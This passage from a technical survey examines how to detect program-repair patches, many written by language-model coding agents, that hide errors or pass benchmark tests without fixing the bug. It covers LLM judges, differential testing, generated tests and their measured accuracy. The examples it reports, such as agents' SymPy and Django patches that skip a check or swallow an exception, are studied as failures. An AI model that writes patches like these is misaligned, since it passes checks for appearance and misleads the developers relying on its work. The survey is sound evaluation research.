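*Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) found that labellers assigned 79 of the overfitting labels on RepairLLaMA's patches without reviewing the patches. Once they had found a correct patch for a bug, they marked its other patches as overfitting. The true share of correct patches in that collection could therefore be anywhere from 37% to about 84%.

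Test records can also be wrong. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and such a copy should pass the tests. On bugs where both GPT-4 and the RepairLLaMA model had produced copies, RepairLLaMA's archive of test results lists 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing, but only 2.5% of the RepairLLaMA model's. Nafis reran 80 of the recorded failures, and 68 of the 71 that gave a clear result passed. A comparison based on the archive would therefore have underrated GPT-4.

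Nafis proposes a way to compare two methods when some labels are missing. Suppose methods A and B each choose one patch for each of four bugs:

- On one bug, A's patch is correct and B's is wrong.
- On another, both choose the same patch.
- On a third, B's patch is wrong, and A's passes the tests but nobody has reviewed it. Let $a$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
- On the last, A's patch is wrong, and B's passes the tests but nobody has reviewed it. Let $b$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

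The difference between their success rates is

$$A - B = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}$$

which can be anything from 0 to 50 percentage points. Nafis calls a comparison open if its range includes zero, because the missing labels could then change the result, and decided if it doesn't. Here, a new test that proves B's unreviewed patch wrong would raise the bottom of the range to 25 points and decide the comparison in A's favour.

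Without the bug on which A clearly won, the difference would be $(a-b)/3$. Testing alone couldn't then show that either method is better, because a test can prove a patch wrong but can't prove it correct, and the methods tie if both unreviewed patches are wrong. Someone would have to establish that one of the patches is correct.

Nafis applied this to 55,466 patches for 488 Defects4J bugs, comparing a learned method for choosing patches with 16 alternatives. Only 3.9% of the patches lacked a label, yet four of the 16 comparisons were undecided. Many papers count every unreviewed patch as wrong, which here would have made the learned method appear to win three of those four. More evidence eventually confirmed those three wins, and the learned method won all 16 comparisons.

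The advantage did not carry over to two new benchmarks, where the learned method did worse than choosing the patch that the most models had produced. On one of them, the gap was between 2.3 and 8.4 percentage points, depending on what the missing labels would have been.

The same analysis shows that Williams and colleagues' comparisons between detectors on RepairLLaMA's patches all depend on the unreviewed labels, so nobody can say which detector is best. Whatever those labels are, though, no detector does better than random reading on more than 14.3% of the bugs that have a correct patch.

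### Judges that see the developers' fix

A general-purpose language model can also judge patches. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, the benchmark of Linux kernel crashes, Gemini 3 Flash is given the developers' fix and its commit message. It judges nine times whether a patch is equivalent to the fix, and the majority verdict is used.

The benchmark's developers compared this judge with people's verdicts on 79 patches from an earlier repair agent. It accepted 20 of the 25 patches that people had called equivalent and rejected 51 of the other 54, for an accuracy of 90%, a recall of 80% and a precision of 87%. Always answering "not equivalent" would have been 68% accurate. The judge's results may be slightly optimistic, because the developers tried four models on these 79 patches and kept the best. The other three were 86% to 87% accurate, which is two or three fewer correct verdicts.

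Equivalence to the developers' fix is also a narrower standard than correctness. The judge accepts a patch only if its structure and logic match that fix, apart from details such as variable names. A correct patch that solves the problem another way should fail this test, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how well the judge would recognise unfamiliar correct fixes.

Judging whether a patch is valid is harder than judging whether it is equivalent to the known fix, even when the judge can see that fix. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied patches that a Google repair agent wrote for bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs. Three of the researchers first judged 52 patches, each using their own list of requirements. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is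 chance and 1 is perfect. When three new people used shared lists, agreement rose to 0.66.

Shi and colleagues therefore gave the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a similar list, called a rubric. A model drafts the rubric from the bug report and the developers' fix, and two people correct it. They tested this on 115 patches that passed the failing test from the bug report. By human consensus, 44 of the patches were valid. The counts behind these percentages follow from the published rates:

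| What the judge received | Invalid patches rejected | Valid patches rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fix | 59% | 16% | 56% |
| Draft rubric | 73% | 34% | 60% |
| Corrected rubric | 69% | 7% | 65% |

People had to correct 44 of the 50 draft rubrics, mostly by deleting requirements. Some drafts required patches to take the same approach as the developers' fix, which explains why the judge rejected so many valid alternatives. The corrections greatly reduced false rejections but did not help the judge catch more bad patches. Even with the corrected rubrics, 22 of the patches it accepted, about a third, were invalid. Human raters had also disagreed about 14 of those 22.

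The judge's reasons for rejecting patches give a rough idea of how common masking was. It rejected 219 of the 504 patches that passed the failing test. It rejected 27% of those 219, or about one in nine of all the patches, for not addressing the root cause. These included both patches that silence the sanitizer and fixes in the wrong place. Most of the other rejections were for breaking rubric requirements, some of them about coding style, so not all 219 patches behave incorrectly. The judge also rejected five patches for supposed compilation errors, although they had compiled and passed the test.

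### Judges without a reference fix

For an unfixed bug, a judge has to work out what a good fix would do. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, describe a filter that Google used in a live deployment:

1. Build the program and run the relevant tests. Reject the patch if they fail, or if the last tests the agent ran failed.
2. Give a language model the bug report and the original versions of the files that the patch edits. The model writes a specification of what a correct fix should do, without seeing the patch.
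3. Give a second call to a model the bug report, the specification, the patch and the test results. It returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score.

One of their evaluations is especially relevant to masking patches because it covers 198 null pointer exceptions in Java. These crashes happen when a program uses a missing value, and a patch can easily hide them by skipping the code that needs the value. Code owners or other reviewers decided whether each patch was correct. The filter raised the success rate for a single patch from 38% to 62%.

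That is a useful gain, but the filter started with a much higher share of correct patches than PraPR's output has. It multiplied the ratio of correct to wrong patches by about 2.7, and the same multiplier on PraPR's patches would give a precision of roughly 10%. This is only an approximation, because the published rates are averages over bugs. The rates also cover only the patches that the filter let through, so they don't show how many correct ones it rejected.

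On 174 bugs reported by people, the filter raised the success rate from 11% to 29%, although the paper's abstract gives a gain of at most 15 percentage points. A patch counted as a success if it passed a hidden test that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so a masking patch that passed this test would also count. Cambronero and colleagues also tried predicting from the bug report alone which bugs the agent could fix, and skipping the rest. With strict settings for both the filter and this prediction step, the success rate reached 53%, but developers saw patches for fewer bugs.

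*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes another industrial judge, a model that predicts whether an engineer would find a patch acceptable. Its developers tested it on 244 patches that engineers had labelled. Acceptability is a poor substitute for correctness, because an engineer might reject a correct patch for using an old library or making unwanted style changes. The survey *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes SWE-Judge, which combines several strategies, including direct assessment, a check for equivalent behaviour and generated tests.

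Cambronero and colleagues warn that the specification may be wrong and mislead the judge. The specification also depends on which files the agent edits. If a missing value comes from one file and the agent adds a null check in another, the model writes the specification from the file with the null check, and its input may not include the code where the value went missing.

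## What does comparing the runs of two program versions reveal?

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and examines where they behave differently. One version's behaviour serves as the standard for the other, so nobody has to write down the right answer for each input. Running the program gives firmer evidence than a language-model judge, which has to infer what a good fix would do and may get this wrong.

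A patched program can be compared with the old, buggy program or with the reference fix. The old program is always available, but it is wrong on some inputs, so a correct patch must behave differently on those inputs. The reference fix is right on nearly every input, so any difference from it is worth investigating. Like Invalidator, though, comparison with the reference fix works only for bugs that developers have already fixed.

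### Inputs that the old program rejected

In the permission example, the old function crashes on a record with no expiry date. The crash is accidental, but it stops the user from editing the document, just as a refusal would. A useful comparison therefore counts both crashes and refusals as rejections, and identifies records that the old function rejects and the patched one accepts. It can also identify records that the old function accepts and the patched one rejects.

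| Patch | Newly accepted | Newly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Real fix | nobody | nobody |
| Deleted check | editors with no expiry date, editors whose access has expired | nobody |
| Unconditional return | nobody | editors with current access |
| Swallowed exception | editors with no expiry date | nobody |
| Substituted default | editors with no expiry date | nobody |

The comparison flags all four masking patches, including the substituted default that the anti-pattern rules, the linters and the guard check missed, and it does not flag the real fix. It needs only three kinds of record as input and no assertions about the right answer.

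But deciding which version is correct requires knowing the project's policy. If the policy were that access with no expiry date never ends, the substituted default would be correct and the "real fix" would be wrong, but the table would be the same.

New acceptances are intended when the old check was itself the bug and rejected valid inputs. The bug report usually describes some of these inputs, so the ones to examine are those it doesn't cover. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give a good example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy refused to create any point, even one at (1, 2), and complained about imaginary coordinates. A coding agent stopped the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. In simplified form, the change was:

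```diff
-if has_imaginary(coords):
+if evaluate and has_imaginary(coords):
     raise ValueError(...)
```

Unlike the old program, the patched one accepts the point (1, 2), as the bug's reporter asked. It also newly accepts points with imaginary coordinates, which nobody asked for. The developers' fix corrected the test for imaginary numbers, so the program accepts ordinary points and still rejects those with imaginary coordinates.

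Some automatic checkers can miss patches that hide errors because they look for the opposite change in behavior. Opad, for example, looks for new crashes, but a patch that hides an error typically removes one.

### How much should a fix change?

*Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* describes an automatic filter for Java patches, usually called PATCH-SIM, that compares which statements run in the old and patched programs, not their outputs. It assumes that a correct fix hardly changes the runs of tests that already passed, but does change the runs of tests that failed.

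1. Generate new tests with Randoop, a tool that calls methods at random, and keep up to 20 that run the patched method.
2. Guess whether each new test should count as passing or failing. To do this, find the existing test whose run on the old program is most similar, and copy its label.
3. Run all the tests on both versions and record the statements in the order they ran. For each test, measure the distance between the two sequences $a$ and $b$:

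$$\text{distance}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)|}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

4. Take the largest distance among the passing tests, $A_p$, and the average among the failing tests, $A_f$. Reject the patch if $A_p \geq 0.25$ or $A_p \geq A_f$.

LCS is the longest sequence that can be made from both $a$ and $b$ by deleting statements. The distance is 0 if the two runs are identical and 1 if they have no statements in common.

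The permission example shows what this comparison can detect. Suppose one failing test covers an editor with no expiry date, and two passing tests cover an editor with current access and an editor whose access has expired. Suppose also that eight other statements run before each call. The tool handles only Java, so the figures below were calculated by hand, treating an edited line as the same statement.

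| Patch | Largest change in a passing test | Change in the failing test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | 0.09 | 0.20 | accept |
| Deleted check | 0.20 | 0.11 | reject |
| Unconditional return | 0.20 | 0.11 | reject |
| Swallowed exception | 0 | 0.18 | accept |
| Substituted default | 0 | 0.10 | accept |

PATCH-SIM rejects the two patches that affect ordinary records and accepts the two that affect only malformed ones, the swallowed exception and the substituted default. Those two meet its criteria for a correct fix, but they return a different answer from the real fix, and PATCH-SIM doesn't examine the answer. It also needs the right passing tests. Without the test for expired access, the largest change in a passing test's run for the patch that deletes the check would fall to 0.10, and PATCH-SIM would accept that patch too.

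The same reasoning applies to early returns. In one of the paper's examples, a charting library crashed when drawing a chart with no data set. The Java version of Kali added `if (true) return;` at the top of the drawing method. The tests checked only that drawing raised no exception, so they all passed even though the program could no longer draw charts. PATCH-SIM rejects this patch because a test that used to draw a chart now skips almost all of that work.

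If the patch had returned only when the data set was missing, tests with a data set would have run much as before, and PATCH-SIM would probably have accepted the patch whether or not returning was the right response. The method can catch an early return that affects too many inputs, but not one that affects only the failing input and returns the wrong answer. For the same reason, it is unlikely to reject legitimate guards such as the real fix.

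### How PATCH-SIM's results held up

In the original experiment, published in 2018, PATCH-SIM rejected more than half of the incorrect patches and none of the correct ones. Yang and colleagues tested it again in 2022 on the PraPR patches it could handle and also reported its results on an older collection of patches from 21 tools.

| Patches | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches rejected |
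|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, repair tools | 62 of 110 (56%) | 0 of 29 (0%) |
| Original experiment, developers' fixes | none in the set | 16 of 194 (8%) |
| Collection from 21 tools | 249 of 641 (39%) | 51 of 237 (22%) |
| PraPR | 210 of 493 (43%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Yang and colleagues, developers' fixes | none in the set | 65 of 175 (37%) |

The perfect score on correct patches was partly luck. Zero false rejections among only 29 correct patches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The PraPR result is even less certain because it covers only ten correct patches, but the false rejection rate is also substantial on the larger sets.

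PATCH-SIM can reject developers' fixes because they often reorganise code. Of the 16 it rejected in the original experiment, ten left the behaviour of the passing tests almost unchanged but ran different statements, such as a call to another method that does the same job. The other six changed the behaviour of passing tests significantly. It isn't clear why PATCH-SIM rejected so many more developers' fixes in the later experiment. One reason may be that it uses the largest change among the passing tests, so every extra generated test is another chance to reject a patch.

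Yang and colleagues describe a correct patch that PATCH-SIM rejected because the patch intentionally accepts inputs that used to cause an exception. A numerical method threw the exception if `fa * fb >= 0.0`, and the patch changed `>=` to `>`. As a result, some passing tests no longer reach the exception. PATCH-SIM treats this as a large change in behaviour that should have stayed the same, although the fix was meant to change it.

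Most of the misses in the original experiment came from a shortage of useful tests. For 21 of the 48 incorrect patches that PATCH-SIM accepted, the only existing test that ran the patched method was a failing one. Randoop also failed to generate suitable tests for 27 patches, including some of those 21. If PATCH-SIM has no passing tests, it accepts the patch by default.

The generated tests helped less than might be expected, since PATCH-SIM still rejected 54 of the 110 incorrect patches without them. Any threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 gave the same result on this set. A stricter threshold of 0.05 rejected nine more incorrect patches but also rejected four correct ones.

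PATCH-SIM and the anti-pattern rules catch partly different patches. The rules rejected 27 of the same 110 incorrect patches, including 14 that PATCH-SIM had missed. Using both would have caught 76 (69%), but would also have rejected the one correct patch that the rules rejected. Ghanbari, who tried to reproduce the PATCH-SIM experiment in 2019, called the idea promising but wanted more extensive tests before drawing a conclusion.

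### Tests generated from the developers' fix

A tool that has a reference fix doesn't have to estimate how much a program should change. DiffTGen, introduced by Xin and Reiss in 2017, generates inputs that may expose a difference between a patch and the reference fix, and compares the values that the two versions compute. An oracle then decides whether a difference is an error. Wu and colleagues note that DiffTGen found inputs that exposed a difference for 39 of 79 possibly incorrect patches. The other 40 remained unresolved, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that a patch is correct.

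*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* studies a simpler method, random testing with ground truth (RGT), which is similar to how Ye and colleagues labelled patches for ODS. EvoSuite and Randoop generate tests that record the reference version's behaviour. RGT discards tests that give inconsistent results on that version, then labels a patch overfitting if it fails any of the remaining tests.

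The experiment used about 4.5 million generated tests on 638 patches from 14 repair tools. People had previously labelled 381 of these patches as overfitting. RGT caught 274 of them (72%), while DiffTGen caught 143 (38%). EvoSuite's tests alone caught 248 and Randoop's alone caught 118, so using both generators helped.

RGT does better than DiffTGen partly because it compares exceptions as well as values, while DiffTGen compares only values. This is particularly relevant to masking patches, because RGT counts it as a difference if the reference version throws an exception for an invalid input and the patched version carries on. This pattern accounted for 31.9% of the failures from EvoSuite's tests, but only 2.8% of those from Randoop's. Since a single patch can cause many test failures, these percentages don't give the share of patches that hide exceptions.

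Exceptions may not explain the whole gap. Wu and colleagues point out that the two methods also differed in their time limits (100 seconds for each EvoSuite run in RGT and 60 in DiffTGen) and in how they chose what to observe. No experiment has separated these effects. For one bug, DiffTGen missed 16 overfitting patches because the changed lines produced no values to compare.

RGT still depends on finding the right inputs. It caught only 9 of the 37 overfitting patches for Closure, a JavaScript compiler, and DiffTGen caught none. Closure needs complex input data and has many private methods, which the test generators handle poorly. Across all the projects, test suites that exposed an overfitting patch covered an average of 84% of the branches in the faulty classes, compared with 51% for suites that did not.

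### Ten wrong labels and six false alarms

The researchers also ran RGT on 257 patches that the repair tools' developers had called correct. RGT found differences in 16. Ten of these patches were wrong, and the people who had labelled them correct agreed. Two of the errors would have been very hard to spot by reading. Each patch inserted the same statement as the fix by the program's own developers, but one or two lines too early, which made the program run out of memory on some inputs.

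The remaining six were false alarms:

- One test set a numerical tolerance to about −1,397, although a tolerance has to be positive. The test generator had no way to know that.
- Two patches threw the expected exception from a different function.
- One patch computed 15.104412573075518 where the developers' version looked up a stored value of 15.104412573075516.
- In two cases, the reference fix was itself imperfect. One of the patches threw an exception when it met an invalid number, while the developers' fix silently ignored the problem.

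In that last case, the reference fix was the version that hid an error. Comparison with the reference can therefore penalise a patch for being stricter than the developers' fix.

The reported false rejection rate is 6 out of 257, or 2.3%. It is low partly because 160 of the patches had exactly the same code as the reference fix, so there was no difference to find. Excluding those patches and the ten with wrong labels gives 6 out of 87, or about 7%, which is a better estimate of how often RGT rejects a correct patch that differs from the reference fix.

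### What the differences look like for coding agents

Wang, Pradel and Liu applied the same idea to 877 patches that three coding agents had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's existing test files, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passed.

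They then used a tool called PatchDiff to look for other differences:

1. Run the developers' tests and trace the calls that lead to the changed code. Choose up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead there most quickly.
2. For each function, give GPT-4o mini both patches and the relevant code. Ask it for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. Run each promising test 20 times with each patch, and discard it if it doesn't pass every time with one of them.

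PatchDiff found differences in 260 patches (29.6%), including 215 that had passed the developers' wider set of tests. Two general-purpose test generators could be tried on 133 patches and found no differences, mostly because they had trouble running in these projects. PatchDiff found differences in 56 of those 133 patches.

One of PatchDiff's tests exposed the flaw in the agent's SymPy patch by trying to create a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation was off. The reference fix raised an error, but the agent's patch did not. The existing tests missed this difference because none checked for that error with evaluation off.

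Because a difference isn't necessarily a mistake, Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Of the 22 incorrect ones, 11 broke something that used to work, as in SymPy, and 6 fixed only part of the problem. The developers' wider set of tests had already caught half of the 22.

The uncertain group is large because many bug reports specify little. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file because the figure contained an object that can't be saved. The agent's patch removed that object before saving and left it empty when the figure was loaded again, while the developers' fix kept it available after loading. The report didn't specify which behavior the user needed.

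Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the accepted patches were incorrect. They assume that the share of definitely incorrect patches in their sample applies to all 260 differences, and they count none of the uncertain patches as wrong. Counting all the uncertain patches as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%. The sample supports the view that many differences matter, but it can't narrow the error rate much beyond this range.

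### Using wrong patches to strengthen the tests

*SWE-ABS* also starts from the reference fix, but it aims to build a stronger test suite for checking many patches. The process has two stages and relies mostly on GPT-5.

In the first stage, the model writes new tests from the bug report, the reference fix and the developers' tests. It then reviews these tests for unnecessary requirements that come only from the reference fix, such as a strict ordering that the report doesn't require. A separate analysis finds code in the same function or class that affects the changed lines or depends on them, and the model adds tests for any of this code that the suite doesn't run.

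In the second stage, the model writes variants of the reference fix that pass the developers' tests but are meant to be subtly wrong. A majority vote of three model judgments determines whether each variant is relevant to the bug and whether it is equivalent to the reference fix. If a wrong variant passes the new suite, the model writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent variant fails, the model loosens the test it failed.

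Most of the improvement came from the model's initial new tests, which exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted code raised this to only 198, while the second stage's tests, which targeted wrong variants, raised it to 251. Running more of the code had done little to close the remaining gaps, so many of them were in what the tests checked.

The final suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) that the benchmark had accepted from the 30 leading agents as of December 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The average score fell by 14.6 percentage points. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the fall was 16.5 points, so its harder tasks did not come with better tests.

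These rejections came after the researchers corrected the new tests by hand. They inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found that, despite the automatic review, the tests for 53 tasks still required details specific to the reference fix. They rewrote or removed the checks that required them. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683. About a tenth of the tasks account for nearly a quarter of the rejections, and any remaining unfair tests seem most likely to be in those tasks.

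The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test. The paper doesn't measure the share of correct patches that the suite rejected. The original tests can have the same fault. Wu and colleagues describe an OpenAI audit in which engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's tasks that models solved inconsistently. The engineers found tests that required a particular implementation and requirements missing from the bug reports.

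SWE-ABS also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to smaller categories such as mishandled data types. In one Django task, 25 patches passed a database password to another program without converting it to text, which fails if the password is a number. The original test used only a text password. The categories don't separate masking patches from honest mistakes, and none covers correct patches that the new tests wrongly rejected.

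## Can new tests expose a masking patch when no correct fix exists?

A test needs an input and an expected result. Tools can generate many inputs, but PatchDiff and SWE-ABS require a reference fix to supply the expected results, and a live bug doesn't have one.

The permission function shows why inputs alone aren't enough. A generator that leaves out fields at random will soon produce an editor with no expiry date, but it can't determine how the project wants such records handled. DiffTGen, by Xin and Reiss, has the same problem. Without a reference fix, it can find inputs on which the faulty and patched programs behave differently, but as Yu and colleagues point out, it relies on people to say what the program should have done.

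Wu and colleagues list possible substitutes for the reference fix in live repair: explicit contracts, tests derived from requirements, existing behaviour that must not change, and review by a maintainer. A weaker standard, that the program shouldn't crash, applies to every program even if nobody writes it down.

### Crashes and memory errors as the oracle

*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev et al., 2017) presents Opad, which applies this standard to patches for C programs.

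1. Take the inputs of existing tests that don't crash the program and feed them to a fuzzer, a tool that changes inputs at random and keeps the changes that reach new code.
2. Run the old and patched programs on the generated inputs and record any crashes. Run both programs under Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors and leaks, on the generated inputs and the developers' tests.
3. Reject the patch if it crashes on an input that the old program survived, or if it causes extra memory errors or leaks.

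Opad compares the patched program with the old one because large programs contain many unrelated bugs. For 53% of the bugs in the experiment, even the correct patch failed at least one test that the old program also failed. A rule that rejects patches for any crash would have rejected those correct patches.

Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75%) from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR. But 248 of those 321 were for a single libtiff bug, and without that bug Opad rejected 73 of 179 (41%). Of Kali's 17 overfitting patches, it rejected 7 (41%). Kali's result is more relevant to masking patches because Kali can do little except remove functionality.

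Opad's crash check increased the number of bugs SPR repaired correctly only from 11 to 12. The additional bug was in libtiff, where a condition was too loose. SPR's first 13 patches disabled the whole branch by adding `&& 0`, but the program needed that branch to handle malformed images. The fuzzer produced such images, the patched programs crashed, and SPR went on to find the correct patch.

With the memory checks also on, the published results include only 10 correct repairs, because those checks rejected correct patches for two PHP bugs. Opad also rejected a correct patch for the libtiff bug that dominates the totals. It had already discarded 238 wrong SPR patches, but it rejected the correct one because that patch let the program run further and reach an outdated assertion, which failed.

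Opad caught the patches that added `&& 0` only because the missing code later caused a crash. If a patch turns a crash into a silent wrong answer, Opad has no new crash to detect. If every record has a role, none of the four masking patches for the permission function raises an exception, so a Python version of Opad would accept them all.

Another problem was that the generated inputs often missed the behaviour that the correct fix changes. Opad's developers checked by hand and found that no input reached it for 36 of the 45 bugs. At least one input did for all five libtiff bugs, but for only one of the six bugs in the web server lighttpd. Opad rejected 17 of the 23 overfitting patches that GenProg and AE produced for libtiff, and 2 of the 35 they produced for lighttpd.

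### Expected results copied from the buggy program

A faulty program is still right on most inputs, so a tool can record what it does and require the patched program to do the same. UnsatGuided, by Yu and colleagues, uses EvoSuite to generate tests this way and gives them to Nopol, which looks for a condition that satisfies both these tests and the developers' tests.

The danger is that some of the recorded results are wrong. Yu and colleagues give this example:

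```java
int add(int x, int y) {
    if (x == 10) return x - y;   // the fault
    else return x + y;
}
```

A test generated with the inputs 5 and 5 has the correct expected output, 10. For the inputs 10 and 8, the expected output is 2, which is wrong, so a patch can pass that test only by keeping the fault for that input.

UnsatGuided tries to remove such tests by adding the generated tests one at a time. If Nopol can't find a patch that satisfies the enlarged set within twice its original running time, UnsatGuided discards the test it just added. This works when the developers' tests contradict the faulty behaviour. In the permission example, the recorded test for an editor with no expiry date expects a `KeyError`. The developers' failing test requires the same call to finish without that error, so UnsatGuided would discard the recorded test.

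But the old function also crashes on a reader with no expiry date. The recorded test for that reader expects a `KeyError` too, and a patch that repairs the function only for editors would pass every test. If UnsatGuided kept this test, a patch would have to preserve the crash to pass.

Nopol found patches for 42 of the 224 Java bugs in the experiment, and only two of them were correct. UnsatGuided's effect depended on what was wrong with the patch:

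| Problem with Nopol's patch | Bugs affected | Reduced | Unchanged | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke behaviour that used to work | 19 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Repaired only some of the faulty inputs | 13 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

(UnsatGuided also made two patches break more working behaviour, for bugs outside the 16 it improved. The first row counts any such patch that already had the problem as unchanged.)

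For 17 bugs, EvoSuite generated at least one test that expected faulty behaviour. UnsatGuided removed all such tests for only four of those bugs. Tests that take their expected results from the old program therefore help detect patches that damage ordinary behaviour, such as by deleting a check or adding an unconditional return, but they do little to detect a patch that swallows an exception only on inputs where the program already failed.

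UnsatGuided turned one masking patch into a correct one. The bug was in the numerical method that threw an exception when `fa * fb >= 0.0`. Nopol's first patch added a condition that contradicted this one, so the method could never throw the exception. With the generated tests, Nopol usually added `fa * fb != 0.0` instead, which is equivalent to the developers' fix. This was partly luck, because none of the generated tests had failed on the first patch; they only led Nopol to a different condition.

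Generated tests can miss incorrect patches even when their expected results are correct. Yu and colleagues used the developers' fixes to correct the recorded results when they evaluated the patches, but no generated test failed on 14 of Nopol's 40 incorrect patches.

### Rules that hold for every input

Someone can state a property, a rule that must hold for every input, instead of giving the right answer for each one. PropR, which Sands and colleagues built to repair Haskell programs, accepts properties alongside ordinary tests. A tool called QuickCheck then generates inputs and looks for any that break the properties.

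Two properties are enough for the permission function:

1. If the function allows an edit, the record has an expiry date and that date hasn't passed.
2. The function allows every editor with current access to edit.

The table compares these properties with the two automatic oracles, assuming that every record has a role, the generator produces all the relevant kinds of record, and the tool has discarded recorded tests for malformed records.

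| Patch | No new crashes | Old behaviour preserved | Both properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | accept | accept | accept |
| Deleted check | accept | reject | reject |
| Unconditional return | accept | reject | reject |
| Swallowed exception | accept | accept | reject |
| Substituted default | accept | accept | reject |

The properties catch all four masking patches because the first property contains the project's policy on missing dates. Somebody has to know that policy and write it down. A bug report may contain part of it, and language models can turn bug reports into tests.

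### Tests that language models write from bug reports

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how far such tests can be trusted. They used the 449 Python tasks in TDD-Bench Verified, a benchmark for writing tests from bug reports. For each task, one tool wrote a patch and another, e-Otter++, wrote a test without seeing the developers' fix. They then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on the patches that passed their generated tests.

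When a patch failed the generated test, a model given the test, the error logs and the relevant code could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. The table shows the share of accepted patches that failed the hidden tests, before and after this refinement.

| Model | Failed hidden tests before refinement | Failed hidden tests after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
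| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

The totals understate the problem with refinement, because most of the patches in the last column had passed the generated tests without it. For each model, refinement produced 22 more patches that passed those tests, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. Overall, Claude solved only five more of the 449 tasks with refinement.

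One of the refined patches masks an error. Django's admin pages were showing JSON data in Python's format, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The refined patch converts the data to JSON, but if the conversion raises an exception, it returns the placeholder Django uses for empty fields. The patch passed the generated test, which contained only valid data. It failed the hidden test, which included a value that can't be converted to JSON, because the page should still show that value.

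The problem remained when the model could not see the generated test and was told only whether its patch had passed. Of the patches that passed the generated test, 13 of Claude's 18 and 12 of GPT-4o's 17 failed the hidden tests. Showing the models the developers' tests worked much better, but 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still broke other tests in the project.

The generated tests may have caused some of these failures. According to *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025), e-Otter++ generated a test that failed on the old program and passed on the developers' fix for 63% of the tasks. For the rest, the test either passed on the old program or failed on the developers' fix. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate errors in the tests from errors in the patches.

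### Can the tests tell correct patches from incorrect ones?

A test that recognises one correct fix may reject others. SWT-Bench, another benchmark for generated tests, included an experiment that used these tests to filter patches. Wu and colleagues report that, judged by the benchmark's own tests, the filter had a precision of 47.8% and a recall of only 20%.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, tested newer models on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 patches by coding agents, about a third of them correct according to the official tests. They use two main measures:

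- **Reference recognition** is the share of tasks for which the generated tests fail on the old program and pass on the developers' fix.
- **Joint validation** is the share for which the tests do this and also accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one in the collection.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest joint validation rate, 9.21%, and recognised the reference fix on 59.29% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 recognised the reference fix more often, on 68.17% of tasks, but had a lower joint validation rate, 7.11%.

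Joint validation is a very strict measure. Each task has an average of 133 patches, and one wrong verdict is enough to fail. If errors were independent, tests that judged each patch correctly 98% of the time would get a whole task right only about 7% of the time. The average rates for individual patches are more useful for judging a filter:

| Model that wrote the tests | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
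|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% |

Filtering patches with GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would raise the share of correct patches from about a third to roughly 70%, but would also discard half of the correct ones. The tasks are harder than average, because Lu and colleagues left out bugs that the models they tried could consistently reproduce. Whether a patch counts as correct depends on the official tests, so any mistakes in them affect the results.

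In one example, from the web server Caddy, the same test file made both kinds of error. A setting that gave the server several addresses to listen on stopped it from starting. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the old version and passed on the developers' fix. But they did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do check, so they accepted a patch labelled incorrect. They also required an error when the setting was empty, so they rejected a correct patch. The bug report specified neither behaviour. Across all patches for this bug, the tests rejected 66.2% of the incorrect ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

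These measures can also help improve the tests. Lu and colleagues used them to choose training examples for a 30-billion-parameter model, which roughly tripled its joint validation rate.

### Testing that an error still occurs

The Caddy tests required an error that nobody had asked for. When a requirement does specify an error, testing for that error is one of the most direct ways to catch a masking patch.

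Yu and colleagues describe, for example, a bug in the Java library Commons Lang. One of the library's methods turns text into a number, and a final L in the text marks a long integer. Given only "L", the method crashed with an error about an invalid index. The correct fix still raises an error, but it is the exception that means "this is not a number".

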